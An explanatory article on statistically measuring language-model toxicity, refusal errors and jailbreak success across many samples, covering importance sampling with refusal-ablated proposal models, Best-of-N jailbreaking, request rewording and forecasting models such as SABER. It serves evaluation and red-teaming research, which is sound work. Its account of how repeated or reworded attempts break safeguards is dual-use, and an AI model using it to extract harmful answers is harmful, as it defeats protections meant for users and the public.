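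*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, with 10 samples per prompt and up to 512 tokens per output instead of 20. Longer outputs, like extra samples, give a model more chances to produce something offensive. Length may also have affected the comparison between models in this test, where one small model wrote about 96 characters on average and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 524. Jain and colleagues suspect that the small model scored well partly because its answers were short and poor.

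They also reported average toxicity, the mean score of all outputs, and the choice of target reversed the ranking of two real models. In the languages with the most training data, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity of six models, 0.197, but the lowest chance of any toxic output in 10 samples, 26.4%. The small model bloomz-7b1 had a lower average, 0.182, but a higher chance, 34.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have concentrated its toxic outputs on fewer prompts, as model B did in the first example. It may also have written many texts that scored just under 0.5, which raise the average without crossing the threshold. We can't distinguish these explanations from the two measures alone. Jain and colleagues nevertheless say that all their measures showed similar trends, and they use only the average in most of their analysis.

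HELM, a large public benchmark of language models, takes only five samples per prompt. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that HELM's default settings can make some models choose the most likely token every time. The five continuations are then probably identical, so they count as only one sample.

Papers sometimes define toxicity probability differently. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes it as the average toxicity score across outputs, but the paper's results are inconsistent with that definition. It reports a toxicity probability of 99.5% and an expected maximum of 0.86 for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, and an average score can't be higher than the average maximum. The percentages make more sense as the share of prompts or outputs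 that crossed the threshold, but readers who trust the stated definition would take them for average scores.

### When the judge changes

Even two studies with the same prompts and the same k may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years, often without announcing it. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, even though 232 prompts had gone from non-toxic to toxic.

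Many of the old scores were clearly wrong. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one that began a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11.

The changes also affected comparisons between models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum for a newly published toxicity-reduction method from 33.2% to 23.6%. Its developers had compared it with older methods whose scores came from earlier versions of Perspective.

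Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time. That will soon be impossible because Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these as a fixed reference for old results and for testing new toxicity classifiers, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for new models' outputs.

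### Counting offended readers

Most people who use a chatbot see one reply to each message. The expected number of toxic replies they see is the rate multiplied by the number of replies, so a rate of 4.2% means about 42,000 in a million. A small rate can still affect many people. OpenAI has estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, and *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) notes that this is still a considerable number given ChatGPT's traffic. In a billion responses, it could be up to 100,000.

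The toxicity probability is a poor guide to the share of outputs that are toxic. GPT-2's 48% on non-toxic prompts is consistent with a share as low as 2.6%, if all prompts are equally risky, or as high as 48%, if about half the prompts always produce toxic text and the rest never do. A million replies could therefore include anywhere from 26,000 to 480,000 toxic ones. Evaluators who have already collected 25 outputs per prompt can calculate the share without generating more text. For a product with many users, the share is more useful than the toxicity probability, provided the prompts resemble what users send.

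The average score is a poor substitute for that share. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* considers a prompt that leads to toxic text 3 or 4% of the time, when the developer wants this practically never to happen. The prompt described earlier fits that case, with one toxic continuation in 25, yet its average score of 0.128 would look harmless.

A publisher that prints a model's text under its own name has a better reason to look at the maximum, because readers may remember and share one extreme sentence and forget the rest. But 25 is an arbitrary number of samples for a publisher too. A publisher that plans to release 1,000 texts without checking them needs to know the likely worst score among 1,000, and it may care more about scores above 0.9 than about those just above 0.5.

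Neither figure measures the risk from someone who sets out to make a model offensive, since the prompts in these tests come from ordinary web text. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) automates the search for prompts that draw toxic replies, to measure the worst-case risk over all allowed prompts. For toxic text, this worst case is often the least important of the three targets, because a person who works hard to get an insult out of a chatbot is usually the only one who reads it. It matters more when that person publishes the result.

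## Refusals: one answer compared with ten thousand

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still help with something it should have declined, or decline something harmless, which researchers call over-refusal. Developers usually publish both error rates as averages over a list of test requests. Researchers who sent the same harmful requests to several models thousands of times got much worse results, although errors in judging the responses may explain some of the difference.

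### The averages in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports two averages. The first is the share of responses that did not help with the harm when Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, including illegal substances and targeted violence. The second is the share of harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects that the model refused.

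Anthropic ran the tests in two settings. In one, it sent requests to the model through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). In the other, the model had the system prompt of the claude.ai chat service. Neither setting included the extra monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
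|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless response rate of the four models on the API, but on claude.ai it nearly matches the best. The system prompt cut its rate of harmful responses by a factor of about 11, from 5.33% to 0.47%.

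The 5.33% also depends on how strictly Anthropic graded the answers. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure, and it counted many such answers as harmful even though they discouraged drug use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar pattern. The model rarely over-refused, and its harmless response rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November, so Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest Fable model either.

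### Why over-refusal suits an average

A user whose harmless question is refused loses some time and can often ask again. The harm from each refusal is small and adds up, so the total depends on the expected refusal rate. If a model had an independent 0.34% chance of refusing each time it received a harmless request, a user who asked twice would be refused both times in about 1 in 86,000 cases. The same model would score very badly on a max-over-samples target, because about 97% of harmless requests would be refused at least once in 1,000 answers.

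The average can still hide a serious problem if the refusals all fall on the same requests. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds may be refused every time. The remedy is to report the average separately for each subject and language. The worst of many answers would not reveal her problem, because it looks the same whether the model always refuses a request or refuses it once in a thousand times.

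Reducing harmful answers can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 10,000 harmful ones, and the rates in Anthropic's tests apply to both. Adding the claude.ai system prompt to Fable 5.1 would then prevent 486 harmful answers and cause 3,400 unnecessary refusals, or seven for each harmful answer prevented. That may be a poor trade if the harmful answers are tips on safer drug use, and a very good one if they are working malware.

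The price rises steeply as the harm target gets stricter. Imagine that a model gives every request a danger score and refuses when the score exceeds a cutoff. The scores vary randomly from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4. The developer can choose only the cutoff:

| Chance of answering a harmful request | Harmless requests refused |
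|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.0005% | 66% |

The last row is what the developer needs for a 95% chance of no harmful answer when someone sends a harmful request 10,000 times. To meet that target, this model has to refuse two-thirds of all harmless requests. A model that separated the two groups better, with harmful requests scoring 8 on average, would have to refuse only about 0.02% of harmless requests to meet the same target.

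On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on both harmful and harmless requests, so a better model can improve on both. But for cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 is more capable than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and it acknowledges that they will keep blocking some harmless uses.

### Ten runs and one average

Anthropic did repeat requests when it tested Claude Code, its coding agent. It ran 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, 10 times each. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused in 90.3% of the malicious runs and helped in 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused in 83.6% of the malicious runs and helped in 99.7% of the permitted ones. According to Anthropic, the later Opus 5.5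 helped with permitted tasks at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious ones at the lowest.

These percentages are averages over all the runs, so they don't show how many of the 61 malicious requests ever succeeded. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 runs. Those failures could have come from as few as six requests or as many as 59. If every request had the same 9.7% chance in each run, about 39 of the 61 would have succeeded at least once.

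Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 100 runs, which could have come from as few as 10 requests. Someone who counted the requests that succeeded at least once might therefore rank Opus 5 above Mythos 5.1, reversing the published order. Anthropic could check this with data it already has. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, it does publish success rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts in the same system card.

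### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues repeated each request far more times, drawing 10,000 answers to each one from each of five fairly small models with public weights. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that includes requests for fake identity documents and deceptive emails, and sent them as written, without any jailbreak. This produced about 3.1 million answers per model. A small language model trained for the purpose scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

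| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to five requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to about 232 requests and Qwen to 200.

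The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers. The researchers sampled the single answer at temperature 0 and the 10,000 at temperature 1, so some requests may have had a fair chance of getting a harmful response even in a single answer at temperature 1.

Single-answer averages from different tests are also hard to compare. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmless answers to 98.4% of these requests, while Fable 5.1 did so for 94.67% of Anthropic's requests. The higher figure doesn't show that Llama is safer, because the two tests used different requests and grading.

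Drawing more answers per request changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers per request. This can happen when one model has a higher risk on fewer requests and the other has a lower risk on more of them. Suppose each answer from model C has a 1% chance of being harmful on 60% of requests, each answer from model D has a 0.1% chance on 75% of requests, and neither model ever gives a harmful answer to the rest.

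| Answers per request | Requests with a harmful answer, model C | Requests with a harmful answer, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.075% |
| 100 | 38% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 75% |

The lines cross at about 1,600 answers. Model D looks worse at 10,000 even though it produces only an eighth as many harmful answers in total. D is the better choice for a company worried about how many harmful answers its users receive, regardless of how many answers are sampled. C is better only against people who want an answer to one particular request, can't reword it, and are willing to resend it thousands of times.

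A large service can receive the same request thousands of times from different people. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They correctly conclude that the service would produce one harmful answer a day on average, but they also give 1 as the probability of at least one harmful answer in a day. The correct probability is 63%. The service would produce none on the other 37% of days, and two or more on some days.

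### Estimating rare failures with a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and even that is too few to measure a failure that occurs once in a million answers. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They drew answers from a less safe version of the model (the proposal model), which often gives harmful answers, and then corrected for how much less often the original model (the target model) would have given them.

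For a fixed request x, let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The per-request failure probability is the total probability of all harmful answers, and multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves it unchanged:

p(x) = sum over y of P(y) h(y) = sum over y of Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y).

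The last expression is an average over answers from the proposal model. The evaluator can therefore estimate it in three steps:

1. Draw n answers from the proposal model and have the judge score them.
2. Give each harmful answer the weight P(y) / Q(y), and each harmless answer a weight of zero.
3. Add up the weights and divide by n.

Suppose the target model can give only three answers to a request, a refusal and two harmful ones, and its true failure probability is 0.01%:

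| Answer | Target model, P | Proposal model, Q | P / Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer 2 | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

Of 500 answers from the proposal model, about 250 are harmful. The harmful answers' weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001, or 0.01%. If the evaluator drew 500 answers from the target model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

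This works well because the proposal model gives the two harmful answers in the same 4-to-1 ratio as the target model. Suppose the proposal model instead gave the first one only 0.01% of the time and the second 49.99% of the time. The weights would then be 0.8 and 0.00004. In 95% of tests with 500 answers, the first harmful answer would never appear and the estimate would be about 0.002%, five times too low. In most of the other tests, it would appear once and the estimate would be about 0.16%, sixteen times too high. The estimates would still be right on average, but each one would be badly wrong.

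The proposal model must therefore be able to give every harmful answer the target model can give, and must not give any of them much less often than the target does. The evaluator also needs the probability of every token under both models, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Multiplying so many probabilities can make the weights extreme. If the target model gives each token 95% of the probability that the proposal gives it, a 200-token answer has a weight of only about 0.00004.

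To build their proposal models, Angell and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less. They then brought the proposal closer to the target by mixing some of the target's token probabilities into the proposal's, and by letting the unsafe version write only the opening of an answer before the target took over. After the switch, the proposal and the target give each token the same probability, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight.

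They chose the strength of these adjustments using a tenth of the requests. An ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target, but building one requires already knowing the quantity to be estimated. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator with only a chat window can't use it.

The method's estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The researchers also tested harmless requests for two kinds of misbehavior, flattering the user and inventing facts. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. The method helped more with flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

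Sampling even 10,000 ordinary answers isn't enough to confirm the smallest estimates. One harmful answer in 10,000 is consistent with a true probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. For one request, the method put Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at about five in a trillion. That figure depends entirely on whether the proposal model found the right kinds of answer, and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer.

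### A new wording can matter more than new samples

Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3, a model from xAI, to rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to get around any safeguards. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests related to biological weapons or hazards, which left 309. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when a rewrite asked how such beliefs "can be most potently spread."

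These examples use the rewrite with the highest of 25 estimates, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The researchers checked for this by drawing 100 ordinary answers to the original and to the worst rewrite for 100 of the requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
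| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen, 100 answers to the worst rewrite produced harm on about the same share of requests as 10,000 answers to the original wording did in the earlier test. An attacker may therefore gain more from a few good rewrites than from thousands of repeats, although finding the worst rewrite also takes work.

Some of the rewrites differed slightly in meaning from the originals. In one original, a customer wants to dispute a credit card charge to trick a shop into giving a refund. The rewrite omits the word "trick" and is phrased as a request for help proceeding legally, so a helpful answer is easier to defend. But the two questions about spreading xenophobia are requests for the same thing, and their estimates still differ by a factor of about 200,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond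 to users who phrase the request differently, and forecasts for untested requests need estimates for many wordings.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method published in 2026 by two researchers at MIT and the AI company Goodfire, also uses a less safe version of the model, but it doesn't weight individual answers. The researchers mix the two versions in different proportions, measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request, and project the trend to the original model. They do the mixing on the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities:

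mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits.

At α = 0 the mixture is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. The researchers found that between these values, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. If a mixture complies 30% of the time at α = 0.3, 10% at 0.4 and 3% at 0.5, each step cuts the rate by a factor of about three. Five more steps at the same pace give an estimate of about 0.01% for the original, so the evaluator never has to observe an event that rare.

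The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. They took the requests that the model had never complied with in 100 answers and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling.

That doesn't make it 30 times better at measuring probabilities. The test measured how well a method ranked requests that eventually failed above those that didn't, so a method could score perfectly even if every estimate was ten times too high. The researchers' version of importance sampling also drew answers directly from the less safe model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to reduce errors. A fair comparison would use the tuned version and check the accuracy of the estimated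 probabilities.

The straight line is an empirical finding, and the researchers say it may not hold elsewhere. A reader pointed out that it could fail if the less safe model usually does harm in one way and the original model in another. The mixtures would then mostly produce the less safe model's kind of harm, and the projected rate would miss the rest. Importance sampling also does poorly in this situation, as in the example with the mismatched proposal, but its estimates are still correct on average.

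The reader suggested limiting the factor by which the mixture can raise each token's probability above the original's. Multiplying these limits gives a cap for the whole answer. If the cap is 1,000 and the mixture does harm 10% of the time, the original must do harm at least 0.01% of the time, whatever form the harm takes. But a limit of 2 on each of 100 tokens gives a cap of 2^100, which is too large to be useful, so the mixture would have to change only the few tokens where changes matter most.

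### How much of the result could be judge error

As with the Broadwaters' prompt counts, false alarms may explain part of the rise. If a judge wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless answers, independently each time, a request that gets 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of counting as a failure.

Missed failures, by contrast, matter mainly for averages. A judge that misses half of all harmful answers cuts the expected rate in half. It hardly affects how many requests show at least one failure in 10,000 answers, because a request with a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer would still have a 99% chance of producing at least one that the judge catches. An evaluator who wants an average should therefore worry about both missed failures and false alarms, while one who looks for any failure in 10,000 answers should worry mostly about false alarms. Anthropic's deliberately conservative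 grading helps reveal failures in the first kind of test but would be a poor choice for the second.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind make mistakes, but they don't report a false-alarm rate or say whether people checked the flagged answers. They confirmed many of their estimates by ordinary sampling, but they used the same judge, so its mistakes would appear in both. In one debatable example they give, Llama-3.1-8B warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes." The judge scored this answer 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

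The results limit how often the judge could have raised false alarms. It flagged at least one answer from Olmo-3-7B on only 17.9% of requests. If the judge's false-alarm rate was the same for every request and every model, that rate could not be much above 0.002%, or more of Olmo's requests would have had a flag. Even if all of Olmo's flags were false, about 68% of requests would still have a truly harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, and about 56% would have one from Qwen2.5-7B. The figure for Phi-4 could fall from 27% to 11%.

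On that assumption, most of the rise for Llama and Qwen is real, and so is their order at 10,000 answers. But the assumption may be wrong. A judge that rarely misreads a one-line refusal may more often misread a long one that discusses the subject before declining. If Llama writes more of these long refusals than Olmo does, the judge's false-alarm rate could be much higher for Llama.

False alarms can distort an importance sampling estimate even more. In the example with three possible answers, a refusal has a weight of 2, ten thousand times the weight of a harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among the 500 answers, the estimate rises from 0.01% to about 0.41%.

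Checking the judge directly would be slow. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.002%, an evaluator would need about 150,000 answers known to be harmless, and the judge would have to flag none of them. Reading the flagged answers is much easier. Olmo had flagged answers on 56 requests. For each request, a person could read the flagged answers from the highest score down, stop at the first harmful one, and count the request as a failure only if they found one. For models with many more flags, a stronger judge could recheck the flagged answers before a person reads them. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, independently of the first judge, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would fall to one in a million, and only about 1% of safe requests would look like failures after 10,000 answers.

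## Jailbreak success as the number of attempts grows

Angell and colleagues mostly re-sent harmful requests unchanged, but an attacker using a jailbreak usually changes the prompt between attempts. A script can make thousands of these attempts in parallel. The measure is again the attack success rate, written as ASR@N for N attempts. Below, a request is "broken" once any attempt on it succeeds.

### A power law in the number of attempts

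Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, varying the prompt each time. They manually checked every answer that their automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. With 100 varied attempts per request, the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%.

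For most models, the results followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model. When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides the unbroken share by about the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at the end of each test, after up to 10,000. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that broke most often.

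A power law is surprising here because the chance that every attempt fails should fall much faster for any single request. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found this exponential fall for individual requests. The average across requests fell more slowly because a few requests had extremely small values of p, so attempts on them kept failing for a very long time.

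Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10% for half of all requests, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then breaks most of the next group and leaves about half as many requests unbroken, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3 8B broke faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to it broke within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

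### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. The average of p, which is ASR@1, is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more the distribution piles up near zero, where the requests are very hard to break.

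The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral has an exact solution in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). The first doesn't depend on N, so we can call it C:

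1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α).

An informal argument gives the same result. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Near zero, the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^α.

An evaluator who has already measured the success rate at a smaller number of attempts, n, doesn't need to know C. Dividing the formula for N by the formula for n cancels it, which gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

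ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack breaks 50% of requests within 100 attempts. The forecast then depends heavily on how much the requests differ:

| Attempts per request | α = 0.4 | α = 0.1 | All requests equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 68% | practically 100% |
| Attempts needed to break 95% | about 32,000 | about 1 trillion | about 430 |

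In the last column, each block of 100 attempts has a 50% chance of failing on any given request, so the chance that ten blocks all fail is 0.5^10. In the other two columns, the first 100 attempts succeed on the easy requests, so the remaining ones are harder. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

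Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew the true ASR@1000. They then gave the estimator only 100 attempts per request.

The paper compares SABER with a simple baseline that treats the observed success rate on each request as its true p. This baseline works badly for hard requests. A request with a p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, and the baseline would then treat it as unbreakable, even though 1,000 attempts would break it more than 99% of the time. SABER avoids this error by fitting α and β to the success counts of all requests together, which accounts for the possibility that some requests with zero successes may still be breakable.

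The abstract gives SABER's average error as 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. The introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract's figure appears to be right, because the 12 individual errors in the results average 1.66. The largest error was about 6 points, for a combination in which SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Some of the other cases were easy to predict because the attack had already succeeded on nearly every request within 100 attempts.

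The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so the curve for one attack or model is of little use in predicting the curve for another. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests seemed to succeed either almost always or almost never for the distribution to fit.

SABER was compared with a weak baseline, but its approach also holds up against the straight-line fits used in earlier work. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, that fitting a Beta distribution to success counts predicted results for large numbers of attempts better than fitting a line to the average success rates, which sometimes predicted rates above 100%. They also saved samples by concentrating on the hardest requests. Whether a jailbreak works on 25%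 or 75% of attempts at a request hardly matters for a forecast of 1,000 attempts, since at least one will succeed either way.

### Where the forecast may fail

If an attack can never break some requests, success levels off below 100%. The ordinary Beta model assumes that every request breaks eventually, so it can predict too much success at very large N. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of their model with a share π of unbreakable requests. ASR@N then can't rise above 1 − π, which is 80% if π is 20%. But an evaluator with 100 attempts per request can hardly distinguish an unbreakable request from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

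The Beta-distribution model can also underestimate jailbreak success. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. In its tests on small open models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Biroli's alternative has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the share of requests that remain unbroken falls faster and faster as attempts increase.

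Biroli fitted both forecasting models to up to 100 attempts and predicted the results of up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, SABER's estimates of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.7 and 1.9, and Biroli's by a factor of 1.2. For one of the two, the absolute gap was small because hardly any requests were still unbroken when the forecasts diverged. The main judge was also poor. A human who didn't see its labels found that only 14% of the answers it flagged for one model were harmful. But Biroli's model kept its advantage with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time. The errors that Feng and colleagues report also tend to be underestimates, as we would expect if Biroli's argument is right.

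A benchmark's size can also distort the end of the curve. Once an attack has broken 399 of 400 requests, the average depends on the one remaining request, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially with further attempts. An evaluator might mistake the sudden drop for a weakness that appears only after many attempts, when it happens because the benchmark has run out of hard requests. Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 seems reasonable on this evidence, but extrapolating to a million would require knowing how many requests have a p near one in a million, which can't be estimated from 100 attempts.

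### Rankings that change with the budget

Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better than text augmentation, the method from the 2024 tests, when each had one attempt per request. By 15 attempts, text augmentation was ahead. The first two rows below follow from the values of α and β that Feng and colleagues fitted, and the last row is what they measured:

| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Text augmentation |
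|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 93% |

α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for text augmentation. ADV-LLM succeeded easily on some requests and rarely on the rest, while text augmentation had a modest chance on many requests, and its success rate rose more with repeated attempts.

The lead at 15 attempts applies when an attacker wants the answer to a particular request and keeps trying it. If the attacker would accept a harmful answer to any of the 159 requests and picks one at random for each attempt, the chance of success depends only on the average of p. With 15 attempts, this attacker gets at least one harmful answer 99% of the time with ADV-LLM and 91% with text augmentation.

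The same thing can happen when a developer compares two defenses. Suppose an attack breaks 20% of requests in 10 attempts against defense X, with an α of 0.4, and 30% against defense Y, with an α of 0.1. X looks better at 10 attempts, but the curves cross at about 16, and at 1,000 the attack breaks 87% of requests with X and 56% with Y. A developer who tested only at 10 attempts would choose X, even if the likely attackers could make 1,000. Biroli finds a similar tradeoff between models. Of two models with the same typical difficulty, the one whose requests vary more in difficulty is weaker against a few attempts and stronger against many.

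Comparisons are even less reliable when the two attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper's claim that its attack was better than an older one, based on success rates of 89% and 31%. The new attack succeeded on a request if any of 392 answers was harmful, whereas the older attack got one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

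The new attack worked by changing the settings that control how a model samples its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with equal numbers of attempts. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% across settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to get a harmful answer, but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before, and many of these succeeded within 49 attempts. They also found that repeating plain requests 50 times at a high temperature got harmful answers to 83% of them on one of the models, so a new jailbreak should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

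A single success rate isn't enough for such comparisons, even when N is reported. If an evaluator publishes the number of attempts and successes for each request, readers can calculate ASR@N for any smaller N and fit a curve to estimate it for larger N.

### One success or success every time

ASR@N counts a jailbreak as successful if at least one of N attempts succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) instead propose counting it only if all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the resulting rate is E[p^k].

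Suppose a jailbreak always works on 20% of requests, works half the time on another 40%, and never works on the rest. One attempt per request succeeds on 40% of requests on average. With ten attempts per request, at least one succeeds on about 60% of requests, and all ten succeed on about 20%.

The two rules can rank models in opposite orders. In the report's first example, model A fails at least once in ten answers on far more requests than model B. But A almost never fails all ten times, while B always fails on 1% of requests.

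Counting a jailbreak as successful if any attempt works is appropriate when the attacker needs only one answer, can recognize a good one, and loses little by failing. Someone seeking instructions for making a weapon may be in this position, since one complete answer is enough even after 99 refusals. This measure is less appropriate if the attacker can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

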